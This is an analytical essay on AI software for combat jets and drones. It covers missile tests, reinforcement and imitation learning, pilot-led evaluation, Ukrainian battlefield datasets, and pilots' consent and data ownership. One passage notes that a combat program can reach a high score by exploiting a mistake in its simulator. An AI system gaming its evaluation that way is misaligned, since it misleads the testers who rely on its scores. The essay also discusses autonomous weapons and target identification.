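Lieutenant Colonel Rafael Ichaso, a Spanish fighter pilot, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an article for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany, that the human pilot's result in AlphaDogfight "might have been even more alarming" beyond visual range. Combat at long range requires rapid calculations of distance, height, speed and missile range, at which computers excel. He is probably right if the software has accurate data. If much of the data is missing or false, the outcome depends more on judging what to believe, which AlphaDogfight did not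 test.

In May and June 2025, Saab and the German company Helsing tested Helsing's Centaur software on a Gripen E, a Swedish fighter, in three flights that simulated combat beyond visual range. According to the companies, Centaur manoeuvred the jet and cued the safety pilot to fire, but the decision to shoot remained with the pilot. They said the opponent on the third flight was a real Gripen D. These flights were closer to modern air combat than the American dogfights were, but three flights are too few to measure skill, and the account comes from the companies that sell the aircraft and the software.

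### Missile firings by uncrewed fighters

Drones have carried air-to-air missiles for decades. In December 2002 a remotely piloted American Predator fired at an Iraqi MiG-25 and missed, and the MiG shot the drone down. The recent firings came from jets designed to fly and fight with much less direct human control.

Turkey's Kizilelma went first, launching two Turkish-made Gökdoğan missiles in late 2025. One was fired at a physical target drone and shot it down. In December an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a jet-powered Phoenix target drone with an AIM-120. *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) mentions both tests but doesn't identify who authorised either shot. Boeing, which makes the MQ-28, said that an operator in an E-7A radar aircraft had authorised the Australian shot and that a crewed F/A-18F had tracked the target. The test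 showed that control from a large radar aircraft can work, at least when no enemy interferes.

The first American shot was less complete. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target", one that existed only as data. An Air Force spokesperson said the missile was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). In Anduril's account, which Trevithick quotes, the company's software received a track of the target, an operator ordered the aircraft to attack it, and the aircraft fired.

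A digital target reflects no radar waves, so the jet could not have found it with its own radar. The test showed that an uncrewed jet could safely launch a missile on an operator's order. The Air Force had approached these necessary steps gradually, first flying with an inert missile attached and then checking in simulation that the aircraft carried out commands precisely. The Turkish and Australian tests went further by giving the missile a physical target, though a target drone does not fight back as an enemy pilot would.

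General Atomics's YFQ-42A had not fired a missile by mid-July, but Rogoway reported that it too has since fired an AIM-120. The Air Force requires a human operator to decide on every weapon release for both designs.

### Telling enemies from everyone else

A skilled pilot also has to know which aircraft not to attack, and the published trials provide almost no evidence about whether software can do this. The only other aircraft in each AlphaDogfight match was the enemy. In the X-62A dogfights, the team had agreed beforehand that the crewed F-16 would be the opponent. The organisers of the missile tests chose the targets. A program could do well in all of these trials without being able to recognise an airliner, a friendly fighter or an enemy pilot trying to defect.

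Testers can't measure how reliably software identifies aircraft in a few flights, because the most serious mistakes should be rare. If the software identified 300 aircraft without an error, they could be 95% confident only that its error rate was below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 correct identifications in a row. They would also need to test it with aircraft, weather and jamming like those the jet would meet in war. A simulator can generate 3,000 cases in an afternoon, but testers would still have to fly real sensors against uncooperative aircraft to check whether the simulated cases were realistic.

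## How AI combat pilots are trained and what they take from human pilots

Engineers have two main ways to train the software that flies a combat jet. In reinforcement learning, the software practises by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good outcomes. In imitation learning, it learns to copy a human expert's recorded actions. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight entry, which beat a weapons school graduate, was apparently not trained on recordings of pilots, but pilots still influenced how it fought.

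With either method, engineers adjust a *policy*, a mathematical function that takes in the aircraft's situation and produces an action. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights.

### Reinforcement learning, step by step

An untrained policy would soon crash a real jet, so it starts in a simulator. The AlphaDogfight organisers built theirs on JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls, and several later projects have used it too. Training repeats the same cycle many times:

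1. The simulator supplies the *state*, which includes the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, the distance to the opponent, and the angles between the two jets.
2. The policy chooses an *action*, such as a movement of the stick, rudder or throttle.
3. The simulator moves both aircraft forward by a fraction of a second.
4. A scoring formula gives the policy a *reward*, which may be negative.
5. After many such steps, the training program changes the weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely.

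Two angles matter most in a dogfight. One is the angle between the attacker's nose and the opponent. The other is the angle between the opponent's tail and the attacker. When both are zero, the attacker is directly behind the opponent and pointing at it.

Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one step. The discount factor *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected value is an average over many possible fights, with different starting positions and opponent moves.

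The discount factor determines how far ahead the policy plans. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed's entry, used 0.99. At 50 decisions a second, a reward one second away keeps about 60% of its value, and a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 1%. This works in a gunfight, where good aim is rewarded immediately. But a missile that hits one minute after launch does so 3,000 decisions later, so the reward for the hit would count for practically nothing at launch.

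Engineers can reduce this problem by having the policy make fewer decisions. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents a simulator for combat beyond visual range in which the policy acts every 0.4 seconds. The policy chooses changes in heading, height and speed and whether to fire, while a conventional flight controller moves the control surfaces. A missile's one-minute flight spans only 150 decisions, so with the same discount factor a hit would keep about 22% of its value.

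Simulation also provides far more practice than any pilot could get. On a desktop computer, BVR Sim ran fights between two aircraft 104 times faster than real time, not counting the time spent updating a policy's weights. At that speed, an hour of computing produces more than four days of simulated combat.

### A reward for getting behind the opponent

Engineers have to express the behaviour they want as a number. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) train one policy specifically to reach a firing position behind an opponent. Its position score depends on two angles (*α* and *β*, in degrees), the aircraft's roll and the distance. With the wings level and the opponent within gun range, the score is √(exp(−(*α*/10)²) × exp(−(*β*/10)⁴)).

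A perfect position scores 1. The score falls to 0.86 when both angles are 5°, to 0.37 at 10° and to 0.03 at 15°. The policy therefore scores higher as it gets closer to the right position, even if it never fires.

At each step, the policy earns 0.05 times this score. It loses 0.1 points for every shot, which discourages waste, and 5 points if it crashes, leaves the area or is shot down. The simulator runs at 100 steps a second, so if the policy collects the reward at every step, one second in a perfect position earns 5 points, the same size as the penalty for being shot down. The balance between rewards and penalties determines how much risk the software will take. A separate attack policy in the same project earns between 1 and 10 points for a kill, with the most for a kill from behind.

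The policy also needs opponents to train against. A strong one would shoot down an untrained policy before it earned any reward, so Selmonaj and colleagues increase the difficulty in four stages. The first opponent flies to random points, and the second heads for the policy and shoots. In the third stage, the policy fights a copy of itself (self-play), so its opponent improves as it does. In the fourth, it faces a mixture of policies that attack, manoeuvre for position or flee, because a policy that fights only itself may learn to beat only one style of fighting.

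### How Lockheed trained its AlphaDogfight entry

The AlphaDogfight simulator rewarded only damage to the opponent. An untrained agent might fly for a very long time without pointing its gun at the opponent, and would learn little from a long series of zero rewards. Pope and colleagues therefore added rewards for intermediate achievements, a method called reward shaping.

Fighter pilots helped define what counted as success for the AI. They use the term "control zone" for a roughly cone-shaped area behind an enemy's tail, about 20° wide at 2,000 feet and 40° wide at 4,000 feet. An attacker there has an advantage that the enemy can't easily remove. Lockheed's team turned the control zone into a formula covering angles, distance, closing speed and height, and trained a policy to reach it.

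The team trained two more policies to shoot from any direction, including head-on. One tended to take close shots that did the most damage but left it open to counterattack, while the other took fewer risks. A fourth policy, the selector, chose ten times a second which of the three would fly the aircraft. Each of the three took up to a month to train, and the selector took up to a week.

The software first fought simple scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added harder opponents, including earlier versions of itself and imitations of other competitors' programs. In addition to self-play, it fought 30 opponents, and it was matched more often against those that beat it.

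Pope and colleagues describe no training on recordings of pilots. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched a few playbacks of the three policies, and the team adjusted the rewards in response. Human pilots also flew against the entrants in practice matches before the final. To choose which version to enter, the team ran each one 100 times against each of three programs and took the one with the best margin of wins over losses.

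A training shortcut may be why Lockheed lost the final. The team made the practice aircraft ten times harder to destroy so that the policies would spend more time in gunfights. Pope and colleagues suspect that this taught their software to value a good future position over immediate damage. Against Heron's program, it tended to stop attacking inside 800 feet and look for a better position, while Heron's kept attacking head-on. Lockheed's software also had no information about the opponent's remaining health, and it let nearly beaten opponents escape.

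The AlphaDogfight entries ranged from hand-written rules to systems that relied entirely on machine learning, so Lockheed's methods may not be typical and don't show whether Heron's winning software learned from recordings of pilots.

### Learning from a pilot's recordings

For some tasks, demonstrating the desired behaviour is easier than writing a formula for it. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* gives air combat as an example, because realistic behaviour may mean following an air force's doctrine and tactics. Rewarding a program only for winning does not encourage it to follow them.

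The simplest kind of imitation learning is *behavioural cloning*. Engineers record a pilot's flight and divide it into pairs of a state and the action the pilot took in it. They then adjust the policy's weights to reduce a *loss*, which measures how badly the policy predicts the pilot's actions. A common loss is −Σ log *π*(*a*|*s*), where *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy gives to the pilot's action *a* in state *s*. A pair adds 2.3 to the loss if the policy gives the pilot's action a probability of 10%, but only 0.1 if the probability is 90%. For continuous actions, such as stick movements, engineers often use the squared difference between the policy's action and the pilot's instead.

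*Reinforcement Learning based Air Combat Maneuver Generation* (2022) traces behavioral cloning to ALVINN, a vehicle that learned in 1989 to steer from its sensor readings. The paper warns that a cloned policy can fail badly after a mistake, because it may reach states the expert never demonstrated.

Even a very accurate copy of a human pilot will usually make a mistake during a flight. Suppose it makes 20 decisions a second for 60 seconds, or 1,200 decisions, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong. The probability of no errors is 0.999^1,200, or about 30%, so about 70% of such flights contain at least one error.

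If the policy returns to the pilot's course immediately after each mistake, it makes an average of 1.2 wrong decisions in the minute, but if it never returns, it spends an average of about 25 of the 60 seconds off course. Recordings of skilled pilots contain few examples of recovery from a beginner's errors, so a clone may not learn to correct them. Its error rate is then likely to rise after the first mistake, so the assumption of a constant 0.1% is optimistic.

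One remedy, called DAgger, is to let the policy fly, record the states it reaches and have the expert supply the right action for each. Engineers then add these examples to the training data and retrain the policy. This requires an expert throughout training, which is expensive if the expert is a fighter pilot. Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, is to estimate the reward the pilot was pursuing and train the policy on that. The policy could then find its own way back to a good position, if the estimate is correct.

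### Starting from a few flights by a pilot

Hybrid methods start with recordings of pilots' flying and improve on them by trial and error. *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control* (Sever, Demir and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to build a substitute for test pilots in simulator studies of new aircraft. The work used two manoeuvres flown by expert pilots for Turkish Aerospace Industries: the Split-S, in which the aircraft rolls upside down and pulls through a descending half-loop, and the Chandelle, a climbing turn that reverses direction.

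The researchers took the rates of roll, pitch and yaw from the pilots' manoeuvres and had a conventional controller reproduce them on a simulated F-16. Fifty-six simulations at different speeds and heights produced 39,480 samples. The controller also acted as the expert in the researchers' version of DAgger, taking over whenever the policy strayed too far. The pilots needed to supply only a few examples because software generated the thousands of variations and corrections.

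The researchers then moved the policy to a simulated aircraft designed by the Turkish company. They retrained about a tenth of the policy's weights on one pilot demonstration of 669 samples. The table shows the mean squared error in the aircraft's rotation rates, where lower is better.

| Stage of training | Split-S error (rad²/s²) | Chandelle error (rad²/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning on the F-16 | 0.154 | 0.015 |
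| After one round of corrections | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| After two rounds of corrections | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Moved to the Turkish aircraft | 0.005 | 0.023 |

Two rounds of corrections reduced the error by 93% for the Split-S and by about two-thirds for the Chandelle, though the first round increased the Chandelle error. Sever and colleagues call the results of the transfer "highly promising", but the Chandelle error was about 50% higher than under simple cloning on the F-16. They tested the transferred policy at the same speed and height as the pilot's demonstration, where it should perform best.

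When the researchers made the Turkish aircraft heavier, the policy could no longer finish either manoeuvre. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second policy that added small corrections, weighted at 0.1, to the original policy's controls. After one to two hours of training, the two policies together completed both manoeuvres without a new demonstration. The reward still measured how closely the aircraft followed the pilot's rotation rates from the old recording.

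Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, did not use cloning. They work for Turkish Aerospace and wanted software that could demonstrate aerobatics to student pilots. A test pilot flew each manoeuvre once in a simulator, and the researchers kept only the roll, flight-path angle, heading and speed at each moment. They rewarded the policy for matching those four values and left it to find its own control movements. A scaled error of *e* earned a reward of 1/(1 + *e*), so a perfect match earned 1 and an error of 1 earned 0.5. They deducted points for sudden control movements because these made the aircraft shake.

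The policies learned loops, barrel rolls and Immelmann turns (half-loops followed by a half-roll) on simulated versions of the F-16 and the company's Hürjet trainer. The researchers also tried 27 other trajectories from pilots, with similar results. They then drew some of the manoeuvres by hand as sequences of target angles and speeds, which required exact knowledge of the manoeuvres but no pilot to fly them. The hand-drawn versions were smoother but looked less human, and the policies learned them just as well.

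Cilan and colleagues say their software can match the quality of a professional pilot. They support this with plots of the flight paths and the opinion of test pilots, but give no error figures. Neither Turkish project involved combat, which is harder to learn from a single recording than a set manoeuvre such as a loop, because the right move depends on what the opponent does.

### From the simulator to the X-62A and back

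Teams working on the X-62A, the modified F-16 used in the American dogfight tests, tested their programs first in simulation, then on flight hardware with a simulator supplying the rest of the aircraft, and finally in the air. Search reports that the training could take years, although one team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did it in six months with a new type of neural network.

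The hardware stage can reveal problems unrelated to tactics. Lockheed's AlphaDogfight team found that the same network gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors, by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions a second, these differences sometimes grew until a win became a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places.

In the X-62A, the programs moved the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot does, and the F-16's flight computer converted those inputs into movements of the control surfaces. Eddins reports in *The United States Air Force's Focus on AI Research and Development* that Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said his staff tested the programs against the training rules that human pilots follow, in simulation and in the air. In the later missile-evasion project, Have Remy, students at the school helped shape the AI's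 training and gave feedback on it, SlashGear reports.

Engineers revised the software as the tests went on, but it is unclear whether they also trained the programs on recordings of the flights. Such recordings would be scarce. If each flight had produced an hour of usable combat, a simulator running as fast as BVR Sim could have produced the same amount in about 12 minutes. Real flights are probably more useful for finding errors in the simulator, which engineers can correct before the next round of training.

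Eddins also credits the X-62A programme with preparing the way for a three-hour flight on 25 July 2023, when AI programs controlled a Valkyrie drone for the first time. A policy trained on one aircraft may need further work when moved to another. When Sun and Tan moved a policy trained only on the F-16 to four other simulated jets, it won an average of 45.5% of its fights, even after they adapted the flight controllers to each jet.

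### VENOM

The Air Force's VENOM project (Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model; pilots call the F-16 the Viper) extends this work from the single X-62A to several F-16s. The first three reached Eglin Air Force Base in February 2024, but an AI program first flew one in July 2026.

VENOM's pilots supervise the software in the air and give its developers feedback during simulations and after flights, including on whether it made appropriate decisions. Test pilots who specialise in new equipment work at Eglin alongside others who test how it would perform in operations, so the developers hear from both. Lieutenant Colonel Joe Gagnon, who commanded one of the two squadrons involved, said in 2024 that a VENOM aircraft would never fly "without a human component".

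The project should also test the training harder. The X-62A's programs received the opponent's position, but the Air Force wants the programs on the VENOM jets to find it with the aircraft's own radar and other sensors. A policy that learned from perfect information may need retraining, because it has never had to handle false or missing contacts.

### What pilots contribute and what software can do without

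Pilots contribute to these projects in four ways, and the training methods differ in how much they need each.

| Pilots' contribution | Example | Methods that can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | One simulator flight for each Turkish aerobatic manoeuvre | Reinforcement learning with self-play. Cloning can copy other software instead |
| Tactical rules and rewards | The control zone in Lockheed's reward | Cloning, because the recording already contains the pilot's tactics |
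| Opposition in trials | Practice matches before the AlphaDogfight final | All of them during training, using scripted opponents or self-play |
| Ratings of the result | Pilots' feedback in VENOM | All of them, if engineers accept a measured score instead |

Recorded actions are the easiest human input to replace. BVR Sim can supply the choices of a scripted opponent as "expert" examples, and the 2022 paper on manoeuvres used a game's autopilot. In both cases, the copied expert is only as good as its hand-written rules.

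Tactical knowledge is harder to remove from reinforcement learning. If engineers rewarded only victory, an untrained policy would rarely earn anything. Selmonaj and colleagues use a simple reward for the "commander" policy, which chooses between attacking, manoeuvring and defending. It gains points for kills and loses them when an aircraft is destroyed or crashes. They can do this because the three policies it directs have already learned to fly and fight from much more detailed rewards.

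Software that can learn to win without human pilots may still need them in its training if it is to fight alongside people. Search points out that a policy trained to copy human behaviour can be easier to interpret. This matters for the CCA because the pilot leading one has to anticipate what it will do. Self-play can produce effective tactics that no pilot would expect, such as the head-on gun attacks in AlphaDogfight. An air force could accept those tactics, penalise them in the reward or start training from recordings of pilots' flying, but a more predictable aircraft might win less often.

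An experienced pilot rating a few playbacks can recognise a foolish manoeuvre, but is unlikely to see a fault that appears once in 1,000 fights. A win rate over thousands of simulated fights could reflect the effect of that fault, but it covers only what the simulator can represent, and a program can achieve a high score by exploiting a mistake in the simulator. Testers therefore need both pilots' ratings and win rates.

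None of this training teaches the software which aircraft it may attack. In BVR Sim's standard setting, the policy learns when to fire, but the simulator chooses the target from the tracked aircraft. The software would learn a pilot's judgement that a contact might be an airliner or a defector only if engineers included such cases in the simulator or the recordings and rewarded holding fire.

A pilot can also contribute in more than one way during a single flight. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes connecting AI aircraft trained by self-play to a simulator in which people can fly with or against them. The researchers plan to record how people behave in these fights, collect feedback from real pilots and use imitation learning to improve the software. A pilot who agreed to act as an opponent would then also supply recorded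 actions.

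## Whether pilots are training their replacements

In May 2024, an Associated Press reporter watched AI fly Frank Kendall in the X-62A. According to the reporter's article, which PBS carried, the pilots at Edwards knew that in some respects they might be training their replacements, or helping to create an air force that needed fewer of them. They continued because they would not want to face an enemy with AI-controlled aircraft if the United States had none of its own.

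The article paraphrases the pilots as a group and doesn't attribute the view to anyone by name. They were test pilots, who compete for the chance to try new aircraft, so pilots in ordinary squadrons may feel differently. Their reason resembles governments' argument from competition. It supports building the aircraft but doesn't settle how many pilots an air force should keep. Other pilots, such as Moscioni and Niemi, disagree about whether software will replace them at all.

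The idea that pilots are training their replacements combines three claims: pilots' data makes the software possible, the software reduces the number of pilots, and this wrongs them. Each could be true without the others. An air force could train software entirely by self-play and still close squadrons, or train it on recordings from thousands of pilots and keep hiring.

### Pilots as opponents in China

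Engineers put data from the X-62A's flights back into the simulator to train its software further, according to the Associated Press. If that data included the movements of the crewed F-16, the F-16's pilot supplied training data just by flying against the X-62A.

In June 2021, the *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, reported on simulated dogfights in which AI learned from the pilots it fought. According to Business Insider's *China says its fighter pilots are battling AI aircraft in simulated dogfights*, Fang Guoyu, a pilot who had done well in an air combat contest, found the software easy to beat at first. Later he won a fight with a skilful manoeuvre, and the software then used the same tactics to defeat him. "The move with which you defeated it today will be in its hands tomorrow," Fang said. His brigade commander valued the software as an opponent because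 it forced pilots to be more creative.

No outsider has checked this claim by state media. TWZ's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* says it is unclear how widely the Chinese air force uses the system. Summaries of the story also differ. Janes, a defence information company, says Fang was ultimately unable to beat the machine, whereas the others describe a single reversal.

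The reports don't explain how the software learned the tactic. A one-minute fight at 20 decisions a second would produce 1,200 examples of what Fang did, nearly twice as many as the Turkish researchers used to adapt their policy to a new aircraft, so the software could plausibly have learned something from one fight. But a combat tactic is harder to copy than a set manoeuvre, and programmers could have added Fang's move by hand.

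Guy Snodgrass, a former instructor at TOPGUN, the US Navy's fighter weapons school, told Business Insider that the software was improving because pilots were fighting it. He was less sure what the pilots gained, because if the simulated opponent is unrealistic, they are learning to beat something they will never meet in war.

China has since connected simulators to live exercises. Pilots on the ground can now fly virtual J-20, J-16 and J-10C fighters alongside real ones in the air, according to Halldale's *China Links Virtual and Real Fighter Training* (2026), which relays a report in the state-affiliated *Global Times*. The system also produces flight data that could help China develop AI pilots, but that possible use is not evidence that China has trained a combat jet on the data.

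### Ukraine's archive of drone footage

The Ukrainian case is better documented, though the people involved fly small drones, not fighter jets. DW reports that Ukraine holds more than two million hours of combat footage and adds over five terabytes a day.

Most developers need labelled images, in which somebody has marked objects such as tanks or soldiers. Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian defence ministry's platform for training AI on battlefield data, has 5 million of them, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (August 2026). These are single frames, although some reports call them videos. At 25 frames a second, 5 million consecutive frames would last only about 56 hours. The frames come from tens of thousands of flights, so they are more varied than 56 hours of continuous video, but they are still a tiny part of the whole archive. A developer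 of AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, who uses the name Walrus, told Euromaidan Press (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*) that the quality of data and labels matters far more than the quality of the model.

About 30 Ukrainian companies use Avengers Labs, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays a *New York Times* report from November 2026. More than 100 use a separate platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which focuses on detecting and intercepting drones. The American software company Palantir helped create Brave1 Dataroom, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

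In September, Britain became the first foreign government to join Avengers Labs. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Britain's defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data, particularly in drones that must work without communications or satellite navigation. The Ukrainian ministry anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Companies can train models inside a secure system but cannot download the data.

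The ministry has used the same data to train a detector for DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system. The ministry says the detector processes more than 100,000 drone video streams each month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, which leaves 30% for people to find. It doesn't state how often the detector marks something that is not a target. The head of one company that trained a model on the platform claimed a false-alarm rate below 5% in training.

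Other models trained on the data guide the drones themselves. In one common arrangement, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself through the last part of the flight. In another, the drone enters an assigned area, finds a target and acts "in accordance with the mission logic", which could mean anything from reporting the target to attacking it. Fakti.bg says most AI drones in use still need a person to confirm the target, although both Russia and Ukraine have used a few fully autonomous ones.

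### How far the software depends on pilots

Ukraine's ministry says a private company would find it virtually impossible to build a comparable dataset, which is probably true of data for recognising targets on a real battlefield. A simulator can calculate how an F-16 turns, but simulating how a half-hidden truck looks through a thermal camera in snow is harder. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, judge that synthetic data is improving rapidly but cannot yet replace real data.

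The footage captures only part of what operators know. Operators decided where to point the camera, and people with combat experience labelled the images, so the models learn some of both groups' judgement about what matters. To copy how operators fly, engineers would also need a record of the control movements that went with each image, but the ministry's descriptions concentrate on labelled targets. The Ukrainian data is therefore better evidence that software can learn to interpret images as operators do than that it can learn to fly or make decisions as they do.

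The dependence is weaker for fighters, because software can learn to manoeuvre by self-play. Real flights matter more for combat beyond visual range, where software must interpret imperfect radar and infrared data. Much of that data would come from the jet's sensors and would be almost as useful even if the pilot were poor. Collecting it takes deliberate effort. American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but the Navy keeps only a tiny share, according to an official quoted by Steckler and Winter-Levy.

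Pilots' data makes some of this software possible and improves the rest. An air force whose pilots all refused to share their recordings could still build a dogfighting program, but it would have more trouble building one that identified what its sensors detected or behaved as other pilots expected.

### Whether the number of pilots is falling

The US Air Force is short of 2,407 pilots and was on course to train 1,500 new ones in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to *Air Force on track to graduate 1,500 new pilots this fiscal year* (Stassis, 2026). To train that many, it moved basic flying lessons to civilian schools and cut the days students spend on its T-6 trainer by 31%. These figures cover pilots of all types of aircraft, not only fighters.

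Lieutenant General Clark Quinn, who commands the training, expects filling the empty posts to take 15 to 20 years, according to AVweb's *Air Force*. The shortage seems to equal less than two years' output of new pilots, but many graduates replace people who leave, and many of the empty posts are staff jobs for pilots well into their careers. New pilots generally owe ten years of service after training, so the Air Force expects to have work for the 2026 graduates until about 2036.

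The Air Force also told Congress that CCA would supplement crewed fighters, not replace them, according to SlashGear's *The US Air Force Will Likely Fail To Meet Congress' Fighter Jet*. The article reports that the Air Force has 1,098 fighters, 47 below the minimum that Congress requires. Stassis (2026), in *Congress may alter Air Force fighter structure*, reports that Congress can now reconsider the structure of the fighter force, while the Air Force proposes to retire older jets. Those retirements may reduce the number of cockpits, but the jets are old, and the fleet's average age is more than 27 years.

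This evidence shows no cut in pilot posts that can be traced to AI. That is unsurprising, since the first production contracts for CCA date from June 2026 and the jets are not yet in regular service. A shortage is also a poor measure of displacement, because it is the number of posts minus the number of pilots, and an air force could end one by abolishing posts. The number of posts the Air Force funds would be a better measure of AI's effect.

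Displacement would probably begin with what the Air Force buys. If it spent $1 billion on five F-35As and 18 CCAs instead of ten F-35As, it would get more aircraft but half as many places for pilots. Squadrons would need fewer new pilots when the aircraft arrived, though nobody would lose a job when the Air Force signed the contract. The 2027 budget request includes 62 crewed fighters and doesn't yet show that pattern.

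The software may also keep new pilot jobs from being created. Suppose the Air Force wanted 1,000 more fighters and needed 1.25 pilots for each. It would have to find 1,250 more pilots when it is already short almost twice that many. If it instead bought 1,000 CCAs and had pilots already flying nearby direct them, it might need no additional pilots. This counts as replacement only if the Air Force would otherwise have bought crewed jets. Given their price and the pilot shortage, it probably could not have bought and staffed 1,000 of them.

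Remotely piloted aircraft are the obvious precedent. When the Air Force expanded its Predator and Reaper fleets, it reassigned pilots from crewed aircraft to fly them, and later created a separate career for remote pilots. Demand grew so fast that crews were overworked, and in 2015 the Air Force cut its daily drone patrols from 65 to 60. The aircraft still needed pilots, who now worked from ground stations, and patrols lasted so many hours that several crews had to take turns.

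That precedent is only partly reassuring for fighter pilots, because a Reaper needs a crew to fly it and a CCA does not. Directing CCAs is new work, but people who already have jobs, such as F-22 pilots and operators in radar aircraft, will do most of it. There may also be fewer support jobs. In 2025, when the Air Force named Beale Air Force Base in California as its preferred location for the first CCA unit, it said the jets would fly little in peacetime and need substantially fewer people than other aircraft.

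In Ukraine, the pressure to automate comes mainly from jamming. Steckler and Winter-Levy write that the radio link between pilot and drone accounts for most failed missions, and that software that navigates and tracks targets would remove the need for that link. One Ukrainian developer claims to have automated 95% of the drone interception process. If that is accurate, the same operators could launch many more interceptors, and an army short of soldiers might prefer that to reducing the number of operators.

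### Consent

The test pilots at Edwards knew what they were helping to build and had competed for such work. Fang knew that the software was learning from him, though he was presumably training under orders. The Ukrainian operators recorded their footage to fight the war, and the ministry later put it to use in training software. Some were conscripts, and some have since died.

American rules give pilots limited protection. Federal rules on research with human subjects generally require informed consent, and the Pentagon's version bars superiors from pressuring subordinates into taking part. These rules would normally cover an experiment that recruited pilots and studied how they fly. They might not apply if engineers used recordings from ordinary training flights to build a product, because the rules cover only research meant to produce general knowledge.

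Armed forces have long learned from their members without asking permission. Squadrons studied gun-camera film in the Second World War, and pilots still spend hours after a flight reviewing what each of them did. Instructors train their own successors. On this view, pilots who join an air force have already agreed to pass on what they know, and using software to learn from them changes only the method.

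Training software differs from instructing a new pilot, who takes one post and may later train others. An air force can copy software onto every jet it owns and may then need fewer pilots. Still, pilots have no right to have fighter squadrons preserved, just as cavalrymen had no right to have the cavalry preserved when armies bought tanks. Losing a future post is therefore a weak reason to say a pilot has been wronged, unless commanders misled him about the purpose of the recordings.

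A Ukrainian operator could have a more serious complaint about what the software does. If he recorded a year of attacks in which he confirmed every target himself, a company could use the footage to train a drone that attacks without confirmation. He may regard such weapons as immoral, for the reasons the ICRC gives, but his work would have helped to make one. This is a realistic possibility. Mykhailo Fedorov, who oversaw the creation of Avengers Labs as defence minister, has since set up an investment fund that aims to put a fully autonomous AI weapon on the battlefield next year, according to Fakti.bg. Anonymising the footage protects the operator from the enemy, but it also makes it harder for him to find out how his work was used or to withdraw it.

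### Ownership and profit

US Air Force pilots have almost no claim to own recordings of their flights. American copyright law does not protect works that federal employees create as part of their official duties, and most flight data would not qualify for copyright anyway. The government's contracts determine what a company may do with the data and any software trained on it.

Ukraine's defence ministry likewise decides who may use its footage. A government resolution of March 2026 sets the terms and excludes companies with owners or business in Russia. Companies pay nothing for access to Avengers Labs but must license any resulting software to the Ukrainian army, Fakti.bg reports. MIT Technology Review's *戦場映像がAI訓練に、ウクライナ戦争が生んだ「新たな金脈」* (2026) describes battlefield data more generally as a source of funds for Ukraine, in a market that no authority yet regulates.

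Private companies also expect to profit. Enabled Intelligence, an American data-labelling company, is set to use 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage to train AI, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026). Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, is an investor in Fedorov's fund. A company that trains a good model on soldiers' footage may be able to sell products based on that model to other armed forces for years.

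Most employers own what their staff produce, so a contractor does not wrong anyone merely by profiting. But soldiers have less power to negotiate than most employees. Hollywood actors went on strike in 2023 and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves. American service members cannot strike, and federal law bars them from joining a union that would bargain for them. The Ukrainian state, however, has bargained well. Steckler and Winter-Levy explain that partners can't take the footage away, so they have to keep dealing with Kyiv to stay up to date. A government with that much leverage could set aside part of any income for wounded operators and the families of the dead. It could also let operators exclude their footage from training weapons that attack without human approval, though this would be hard to enforce once a company had trained a general model.

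Pilots also have a duty to reduce the danger to their comrades. If recordings from experienced pilots helped an uncrewed jet draw missile fire away from a crewed one, a pilot who withheld his data to protect his career would leave others at greater risk of death. Most pilots would probably find that hard to defend, and the pilots at Edwards gave a similar reason for continuing. But the duty to share data with the people it could protect does not require pilots to accept that a company may resell the results, or that their air force may use them in any weapon it likes.

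### Fewer experts to learn from and to judge

An air force that relied on software and let its pilots' skills decline would have less expert flying to record and fewer people able to tell whether the software fought well. Self-play reduces the need for recordings, but the air force would still need people who can judge the software. Old recordings would only partly make up for the lack of new ones. Steckler and Winter-Levy warn that battlefield data loses value as wars change, and the same should apply to recordings of a pilot's tactics once an enemy has a new missile.

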